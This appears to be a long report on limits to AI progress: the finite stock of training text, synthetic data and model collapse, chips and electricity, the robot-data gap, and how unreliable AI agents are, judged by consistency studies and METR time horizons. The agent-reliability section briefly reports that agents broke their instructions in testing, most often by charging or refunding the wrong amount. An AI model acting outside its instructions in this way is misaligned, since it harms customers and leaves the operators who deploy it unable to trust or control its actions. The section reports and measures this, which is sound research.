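Models can also write the training text themselves. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to the researchers' estimate of all the high-quality text in Common Crawl. That is clearly enough text, but a model that trains on its own writing may not learn anything new and may forget some of what it knew.

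This kind of forgetting is called model collapse. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new documents. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about it, and neither would any model trained on the second one's output. *RePro* (2025) cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output degenerated rapidly, and a later analysis that attributes this to the loss of rare knowledge.

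But the second model in the example omits the disease only because its training data contains no human text. If the developer keeps the original documents in the training data, information about the disease stays there too. Villalobos and colleagues list several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem, and developers have no reason to delete the human text they already hold. Collapse is a good reason to use synthetic data carefully, but it does not show that synthetic data cannot work.

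Developers who collect new text from the web get a mixture of human and AI-generated writing. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by the software company Ahrefs that found AI-generated material in 74% of newly published web pages, and an estimate that 30–40% of the text on the active web is synthetic. The first figure presumably includes pages with a single AI-written paragraph. Even so, the supply of new human text is probably growing more slowly than the web as a whole.

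Synthetic data made by rewriting human text should carry less risk of collapse than text a model writes freely, because the content still comes from people. *RePro* trains a language model to rewrite web pages faithfully for pretraining, because the usual filters discard much of what developers collect. Synthetic text has become common enough to change scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have added a term for the synthetic share of training data.

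### Practice and paid experts

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks also produces synthetic data, but a program such as a proof checker picks out the successful attempts. The new information comes from the checker, so the model can learn something that was not in its own output. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself.

This is the best answer so far to the finite stock of text, because developers have already used it to keep making progress. It is unclear how many other skills a model can learn in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that an AI system can test changes to AI software quickly, whereas advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Tasks without checkable answers are even harder to learn this way.

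Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens. Adding them to the stock in the worked example would delay the date by three and a half months.

Paying people makes much more sense when data for a particular skill is missing. If 500 tax accountants each documented how they handled 200 difficult cases, they would produce little text by pretraining standards, but possibly more than the web contains on how accountants reason through such cases. The 2022 paper suggested that well-funded companies or governments could produce high-quality data for niche subjects, perhaps by recording people's screens as they work. Neither version of the paper measures how much a model improves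 per dollar spent this way, which is needed to estimate how quickly money can fill the gaps.

### Learning from fewer examples

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought accepts that this is true of today's algorithms, but argues that AI systems could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Gathering the data for every job might then take only a few months.

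People show that such efficient learning is possible, though they start with whatever evolution has built into the brain. But the reply depends on AI discovering an algorithm that human researchers have not found, using only skills it can practise in a data centre. If it can, data would slow automation without stopping it, as the article's title says. If AI research itself depends on skills for which there is little data, AI could fail to find the algorithm.

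Ordinary progress in efficiency may matter sooner. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly by making better use of data. They do not know how much of the gain comes from data, but if all of it did, it would slightly more than offset the 2.4-fold annual growth of training sets.

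### Chips and electricity as rival limits

Even with unlimited text, developers would need chips to train on it and electricity to run them. These inputs are growing at very different rates:

| Input | Growth factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 5 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3 | Epoch AI |
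| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 | Epoch AI |
| Text on the web | 1.03 | Kim and colleagues |

The figure for power capacity comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Training runs cannot grow twice as fast as the supply of chips forever, because each new run would need a larger share of the world's chips or more months to finish. When their growth slows, demand for text will grow more slowly too. The best amount of text grows with the square root of the computing budget, so training sets should grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year if computing power grows fivefold, but only 1.6 if it grows by a factor of 2.5. If the growth of training sets had slowed to that lower rate at the start of 2026, the date in the worked example would move from the end of 2027 to the second half of 2029.

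Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the 2025 limit on chip production to memory and packaging (the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit) rather than to the processors themselves. Electricity is mainly a local constraint. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption rose by 17% that year and should double by 2030. The world can probably generate that much, but a developer needs a gigawatt or more at one site, and building such a site takes about two years.

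The Epoch study that The Decoder describes estimates that chip factories could support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. By the square-root rule, that run would ideally use about 1,700 trillion tokens of text, more than five times the effective stock. On these estimates, the supply of public text would limit training before the supply of chips does. But the study described data as the most uncertain of the limits, and in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects synthetic data and other media to make the shortage "surmountable". Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits on energy, chips or data.

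Developers' spending is some evidence that data is not yet their main constraint. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues observed that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Five large technology companies have since increased their capital spending to more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly because of data centres, and a further 75% increase is due in 2026. Developers do not publish comparable figures for data, but they probably spend far less on it.

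### Buying data with computing power

The limits on computing power and data are partly linked, because a developer with plenty of chips can get by with less text, for example by training a larger model on the same amount. In a simple mathematical model by Villalobos and colleagues, with the stock of text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this can deliver as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in computing power would with unlimited text. Beyond that, making the AI model larger hardly helps. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, so training larger models could by itself push the limit from 2028 to about 2031.

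Kim and colleagues found that training several models separately and averaging their predictions works even better. Each model seems to learn different patterns from the same text. In their tests, the average of three small models predicted new text better than their formula suggested a single model of any size could. Averaging more and larger models gave results that would have required about five times as much text with the standard method. In the worked example, five times as much text would last almost two years longer.

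Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the gain. The main reason for caution is scale, since their main experiment used 200 million tokens and Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as many. They extrapolate that the savings will persist with more data, but nobody has shown this for a leading model.

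Generating synthetic text and training on verifiable tasks also use computing power to make up for missing data. None of these methods can supply facts that no text, checker or experiment provides. For example, averaging a thousand models trained on the same web pages would still yield very little information about daily life in Ethiopia, because those pages contain little about it.

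## Why robots lag, and whether more data would fix it

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but nobody yet sells a robot that can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or in an intelligence test, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives the example of picking up a wine glass. A robot has to perceive exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them around it correctly.

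Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain circuits for both so thoroughly that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people do it slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

A rival explanation is that the paradox only reflects which kinds of data happened to be plentiful. People have published trillions of words of reasoning and argument, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while washing up. Had it been the other way round, robots might now be more capable than chatbots. But data can't fully explain the paradox, because early chess programs won mainly by searching through possible moves and needed no large archive of games.

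Walking fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Animals walked long before any of them had hands, so by that explanation walking should be harder to automate than handling objects, yet robots learned it first. Walking, like chess, is something a machine can easily practise inside a computer.

### What a simulator can teach

The newsletter Understanding AI describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, taught its robot to walk. Figure built a virtual copy of the robot in a physics simulator and used reinforcement learning to train it over millions of attempts, which fit years of simulated practice into a few hours. The resulting program also worked on the physical robot. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers had sawn the legs in half. Nearly every company that makes humanoids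 now teaches them to walk this way.

Manipulation, the roboticists' term for handling objects, is much harder to learn in simulation. A virtual robot that moves at random may try millions of times to hammer in a nail without one success to learn from. When researchers set a simulated robot this task in 2017, rewarding it only for driving in the nail did not work. Rewarding intermediate steps as well, such as picking up the hammer, worked after 50 hours of training, though the robot's technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations to start from, the robot needed about six hours and hammered better.

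Even with demonstrations, handling objects is physically harder than walking. A walking robot touches the ground in only a few places, the ground is usually hard, and the robot can often correct a small error with its next step. A hand touches an object in many places that change from moment to moment. Whether the grip holds depends on microscopic roughness and on how much the finger and the object deform, both of which are very hard to measure and therefore to simulate. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports that simulators also reproduce sensor noise badly. Laundry is harder still, which Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* attributes to the unpredictable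 way fabric crumples and creases.

Developers try to make up for inaccurate simulations by varying them, hoping that a robot that copes with thousands of slightly inaccurate environments will also cope with the real world. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 different environments. Their model could then do several tasks with a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tightly fitting parts because simulators do not yet model these accurately enough. Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less optimistic about simulation than the project's co-supervisor.

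### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and warehouse carts, thinks that most developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts with the three great successes of learning from large datasets: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that engineers first put the data for these systems into a form that suits human senses or human language, although people often describe the systems as learning everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, usually receive sound already split into frequency bands by methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs.

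Touch has no such history, and without a standard way to record, store, transmit and replay it, engineers do not know which parts of the signal to keep. Yet human hands depend on it. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of the hand records none of their signals. Brooks concludes that robots cannot learn human dexterity from any amount of video.

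He also suspects that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual method trains a robot to map its current sensor readings directly to its next movement. People often seem to follow a plan instead and adjust it by touch as they go.

The fact that people rely on touch may not mean that robots need it. The woman in the video had just lost the feeling in her fingertips after a lifetime of using it, whereas a robot that never had it might learn to rely on other cues. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader recalled that sceptics once thought language models could never master language without experiencing the things that words refer to. Brooks concedes that those models surprised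 him too. But people write about almost everything they experience, while video may capture so little about force that no amount of it would be enough.

Brooks's argument is also compatible with robots doing a good deal of housework. He quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels and T-shirts takes little more than a pinching grip, a view of the cloth and a precision of one to three centimetres. A robot that folds towels well is therefore not evidence against Brooks's argument. Finding one object by feel in a full bag would be a much better test, as would some of the fifteen challenges Holson has proposed, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

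### Hands, batteries, falls and prices

Even a perfect controller would need a body that can do the work. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) notes that some robot hands now have up to 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways the joints can move), slightly more than a human hand. He adds that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip. But the sensors do not withstand heavy use, and no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human hand.

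A robot also has to carry its own power supply. A wheeled robot can carry more weight than a legged one, so batteries and electronics are less of a problem, but it can't climb stairs. In a factory, short battery life may be only a nuisance. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* mentions a UBTECH humanoid that swaps its own battery.

Falls are more serious. Humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls anyway, its legs can swing with enough force to cause severe injuries. Doubling every dimension of a small, harmless-looking humanoid makes it eight times as heavy and doubles the height its weight falls from, so the fall releases sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, but a home robot could not help an elderly person out of bed from that distance.

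Price looks like the smallest of these obstacles. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. If NEO saved its owner an hour of housework a day, the subscription would cost about $16 per hour saved. Many households would probably pay that for a robot that did the work well.

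### The 100,000-year data gap

To quantify the shortage of robot data, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that developers use to train a large model. As a rough check, reading the 12 trillion words in Llama 3's training set at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 91,000 years.

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, had 3,500 hours in September 2026, or about 1/250,000 of that. Older open collections usually count recorded attempts instead of hours, and *MOVE* (2025) puts the Open X-Embodiment dataset at about a million attempts. Some private collections are much bigger. Goldberg reports that machines made by Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, recorded 22 years of work in four years. That is about 190,000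 hours, or roughly 1/4,500 of the hundred thousand years, but all of it is package handling.

In the best-known version of the argument, Goldberg says that the largest dataset from remotely operated robots contains about one year of data and took a little under a year to collect, so at that rate robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. But the rate is rising, so the table assumes that developers collect one year of data in the first year and that the amount they collect each year then grows by a constant factor.

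| Annual growth factor | Years to collect 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 |

The cost isn't prohibitive for the AI industry either. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 876 million hours of work would cost $17.5 billion before equipment, less than 5% of what five large technology companies spent on capital in 2025. The work would take about 440,000 people a year of full-time work, which robotics companies could not easily organise.

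### Hours of reading and hours of action

The 876 million hours measure how much text developers had, and a robot may need a quite different amount of practice. Goldberg expects robots to need more, because he considers physical skills more complex than language. One reason to expect less is that current robot models often build on models that have already learned from text and images what a towel is and where people keep it, so the robot data only has to teach the movements.

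Another way to compare the two is by the amount of data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the biggest language models receive in training. Yet at 12 waking hours a day, four years are about 17,500 hours, a 50,000th of Goldberg's figure. Measuring by data instead of time therefore shifts the comparison in the child's favor by a factor of 2.5 million.

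Neither volume nor time is a good measure of what a learner gets out of the data. Much of the volume of video is repetition, since each frame is almost the same as the last. Time is misleading because some hours contain far more variety than others. An hour of reading covers some 15,000 words and can describe dozens of situations, while an hour of towel folding may repeat the same few movements a hundred times. A robot would learn less from a million hours in one laundry room than from a thousand hours in each of a thousand homes.

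*EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of video of people handling objects, filmed from the wearer's point of view. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, with no sign of the gains levelling off. This error was a good guide to performance on real robots. Reaching 876 million hours would take about 15 more doublings, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the range tested.

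Other results are less encouraging. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found that a robot's ability to handle new objects improved with the number of objects in its training data, but approached an upper limit. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes coping with new situations from moving precisely. More varied data helps with new situations, but a robot that recognises many kinds of plug may still be too imprecise to insert them into a socket. Precision depends on the quality of the manipulation data, so developers need to consider quality as well as hours of data.

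### Five ways to collect robot data

Remote operation produces the most direct data. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* says a complete mobile kit now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to cost. Labour is a larger problem than equipment, because eight hours of tedious work yield only eight hours of data. Operators also feel little or none of the force on the robot's hands and can seldom control its fingers separately, so a robot that only imitates them will be no more dexterous than they are at the controls.

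Filming people is cheaper because it needs no robot. A startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps, so it could sell the recordings. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year on paying people to film themselves doing chores. If all of that went to wages of $20 an hour, it would buy 50 million hours, or 6% of the gap. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that it first tried to buy data, but no supplier could provide the amount, variety and quality it wanted.

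YouTube already has about 35,000 years of video, more than a third of Goldberg's target. But precise three-dimensional finger movements are difficult to reconstruct from flat video, which also doesn't show how hard the fingers press. The movements are also those of human hands rather than robot hands. *EgoScale* partly addressed this problem by following the human video with a small set of matched recordings of people and robots.

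Sensor gloves record some of what a camera misses. Sunday Robotics makes gloves for about $200 a pair or less, with the same shape and sensor layout as its robot's hands, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). This makes the recordings easy to transfer to that robot, but presumably less useful for one with different hands. Someone still has to wear the gloves for an hour to record each hour of data.

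Simulation is the only source that avoids this limit, since a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. It takes computing power and engineers' time, and it is weakest at modeling the physics of contact. More simulated hours don't help if the friction is wrong in all of them.

Robots that do useful work generate data as a by-product, and customers pay for it. But a robot has to be fairly good before anyone will use it, which Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and have people on hand to help, but they have handled more than 100 million packages. The company has since moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach,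 and it isn't clear how many such steps it would take to get from handling parcels to bathing a patient.

Data from one robot may also be of limited use to another. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) surveys robot foundation models, which are large models trained on varied data and then adapted to many tasks or machines. It concludes that researchers still lack a clear account of which differences between robots more data can overcome and which will always require engineering on the particular machine.

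### The debate in *Science Robotics*

Six prominent roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at the field's largest research conference in May 2025, and *Science Robotics* published a summary that August. Grassmann's *Will Data Solve Robotics?* explains that the organisers had assigned the sides, and that the speakers moved towards their real opinions during the discussion. The opening statements are therefore useful as the best case for each side, but not as evidence of what the speakers believe.

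Daniela Rus of MIT argued for using data because physics-based models work well in controlled surroundings but fail outside them. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she said that no model derived from basic principles can capture folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Her colleague Russ Tedrake trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech added that learning from data gives a fragmented field a common foundation, and that theory can come later, just as engineers built good sailing ships long before anyone understood the physics of sailing.

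The opposing side did not claim that robots could do without data. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that a new example is useful only if it contains new information, so collecting more of the same is wasteful. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where a failure could hurt someone. People have at least a chance of predicting when a model will fail if they understand it. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that a robot that handles more than 99% of situations correctly can still cause a catastrophe in the rest, and that data about rare situations is scarce by definition.

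Rare events are a problem for hand-built systems too, since engineers cannot write rules for situations they haven't thought of. Park's argument is stronger as a case for combining the methods, which Goldberg recommends and most of the speakers seem to favour. The methods are also less separate than the title of the debate suggests because, as someone in the audience pointed out, simulated data comes from a physical model.

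Goldberg even accepts that learning from data will eventually overtake traditional engineering and produce general-purpose robots. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* agrees that data will solve robotics "eventually". Estimates of how long this will take differ widely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Brooks wrote six months later that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

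### What robots have done in unfamiliar homes

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of how well robots work. Newman notes that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, that the company may have arranged the room to avoid difficulties, and that editing can make the robot look faster than it is. Goldberg said in 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass, and within weeks Sunday Robotics was presenting one that handled glassware. Goldberg and the company could both be right if he meant picking up any wine glass dependably. The useful facts are how many times a robot tried, where, how often it succeeded, how long it took and whether anyone helped.

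Figure published some of these in September 2026 for its model Helix 2.5. The company tested its humanoid in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room by putting scattered objects in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in a blind evaluation. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Figure says that nobody directly intervened, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

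The 56% is less informative than the comparison with a model that had the same hardware and the same training on the three chores, but no pretraining on Figure's recordings of people. That model succeeded only 9% of the time. No single chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of the recordings, so the robot evidently learned something general from watching people do other things. This is good evidence that human video helps, and it weakens the broadest version of Brooks's objection. But all three chores can be done with a simple grip and good eyesight, so the test doesn't refute his narrower claim about touch. The company also reported these results itself, and no independent researcher has reviewed them.

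In July 2026, Sunday Robotics reported a much higher success rate for a single chore. It says its model ACT-2 folds laundry with 99.1% success in places the model has never seen, or about one failure in 111 attempts. The clothes ranged from baby clothes to size 8XL shirts. The company is also testing ACT-2 on vacuuming, tidying toys, fastening zips and making coffee, but does not yet consider it reliable at any of these. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, complains that progress is hard to judge because every demonstration in the industry uses a different robot, setting and object. His own company's result is also hard to compare with others. Figure's robot had to find its way around a home and complete a longer job, so the gap between 56% and 99.1% doesn't show which model is better.

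Speed is easier to judge in factories. An earlier Figure robot spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, placing metal parts for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added barriers and partitions around it and improved the plant's wireless network. The robot's durability was an achievement, but conventional industrial robots have done very repetitive jobs behind barriers for decades, and about five million of them were in operation worldwide in 2025.

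Investors are betting on a much larger market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that venture capital for humanoid startups has more than doubled from its 2025 record. Andrei Danescu, head of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told him that a demonstration is easy to put together and that the real test is a year or two of operation at a hundred sites. No one has published results from a comparable trial of a humanoid robot.

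### Whether robotics is a separate barrier

Much of the difficulty in robotics resembles problems AI has elsewhere. The shortage of robot data is an extreme case of a skill lacking useful training data. A robot that makes a bed in just over half of its attempts is unreliable, which matters more when a mistake can break something or hurt someone. If these were the only obstacles, robotics would not need a separate place on a list of technical barriers, and enough recordings and better training methods would overcome them.

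Remote operation is a rough test of whether the robot's body is also an obstacle, because a person supplies the intelligence while the hardware stays the same. If the operator can use the robot to make a bed, the hardware is good enough for that task, and only software and data are missing. 1X relies on remote operation for NEO, which will arrive with basic abilities and let its owner book a remote expert for chores it has not mastered. For beds, towels and scattered toys, then, the barrier seems to be mostly data and reliability.

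If the operator can't do the job either, better software alone may not help. The problem could be the hand, or just controls that don't let the operator feel enough of what the hand is doing. Either way, nobody can demonstrate the task on that robot, so the data can't be collected. For example, a robot needs a durable hand with a good sense of touch before anyone can record it finding a key at the bottom of a full bag. For work of this kind, which includes a good deal of nursing and repair, robotics is a separate barrier, and the lack of data is partly due to the lack of suitable hardware.

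## How unreliability limits what AI can be given to do

Software agents are AI models that use a computer's tools to carry out tasks. Like Figure's household robot, they can do many things, but it is hard to predict when they will fail.

A system has the ability to do a task if it can ever succeed at it, and it is reliable if it nearly always succeeds. Some work needs only ability. A mathematician who wants a proof can let a model try a hundred times, because a proof checker will pick out an attempt that works. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs reliability. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 99% of them right, it still makes 100 mistakes a day, and the company doesn't know which requests it got wrong.

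### Four parts of reliability

An average success rate leaves out much of what an employer would want to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, based on how engineers assess aircraft, cars and nuclear power stations.

| Part of reliability | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result each time | Five runs of every task |
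| Robustness | Changed conditions do not throw it off | Reworded requests, new data formats and deliberate tool failures |
| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | It stays within its instructions, and any breach does little harm | Another AI model looks for breaches and grades them |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

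Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Recent models are better calibrated, which means their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which answers to check. Models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

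The newest models also broke the rules much less often. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high average score.

The researchers' definition of consistency explains some of the slow progress. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that used to succeed in 10% of runs and now succeeds in 90% scores 0.64 both times, though employers would prefer the newer one. The researchers reasonably wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, but this means the score can stay flat while agents become much more useful. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and includes few airline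 tasks. It is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve the other qualities, but weaker evidence that reliability has stalled.

### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability rises to about 90%, but with 1,000 steps it falls to 37% again. An agent that takes on tasks ten times as long therefore needs an error rate per step about ten times lower to stay as reliable.

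Early agents seemed to fail in roughly this way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that they often had the skills for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in a row.

METR summarises this with time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Task length here is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working.

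### Ord's half-life

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, again measured in human time. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task as a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If that horizon is h, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). The longest task it can complete with probability p is

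h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under this rule, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% reliability and 14 minutes at 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. The rule also means that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough comparison with Ord's rule. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", and for 16 hours the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 5 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives it as 4 hours. Both figures are shorter than predicted, and the real gap may be larger because 16 hours is a lower bound.

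METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, adds that the data are too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%. A 99% horizon is therefore an extrapolation well beyond the evidence.

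The choice of curve makes a large difference. The table below compares Ord's rule with two curves drawn through both of Mythos's figures, taking 16 hours as exact. The Weibull curve allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. METR uses the other curve, the log-logistic.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
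| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 2 min | 4 min |

Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate falls over the course of a task. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are probably even shorter than his rule implied. In one of his examples, the two curves differ by a factor of 20 at 99%, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

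### Bad luck or hard tasks

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall over the course of a task because some tasks are harder than others, even if the agent doesn't become more dependable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per hour and the other half 50%. The agent completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62% of two-hour tasks and 55% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to fall from 26% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 11% in the third, although it never changes within any task.

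Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the kinds of curves METR and Hamilton use cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Running the same task several times is more informative. If failures are random, an agent should succeed on some runs and fail on others, but if certain tasks are beyond its ability, repeated runs of a task should have the same outcome. Zhao cites a count in which all runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

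Zhao's own analysis finds no model whose repeated runs clearly support a falling failure rate. For five leading models on METR's older task suite, the analysis suggests a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot test. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao notes that the results could instead mean that the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI, which is perhaps the simpler explanation.

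If an agent fails at random, someone has to check everything it does. But if it always fails at certain tasks and always succeeds at others, its users can learn which tasks it succeeds at and delegate those with much less checking.

### Ratings by thousands of workers

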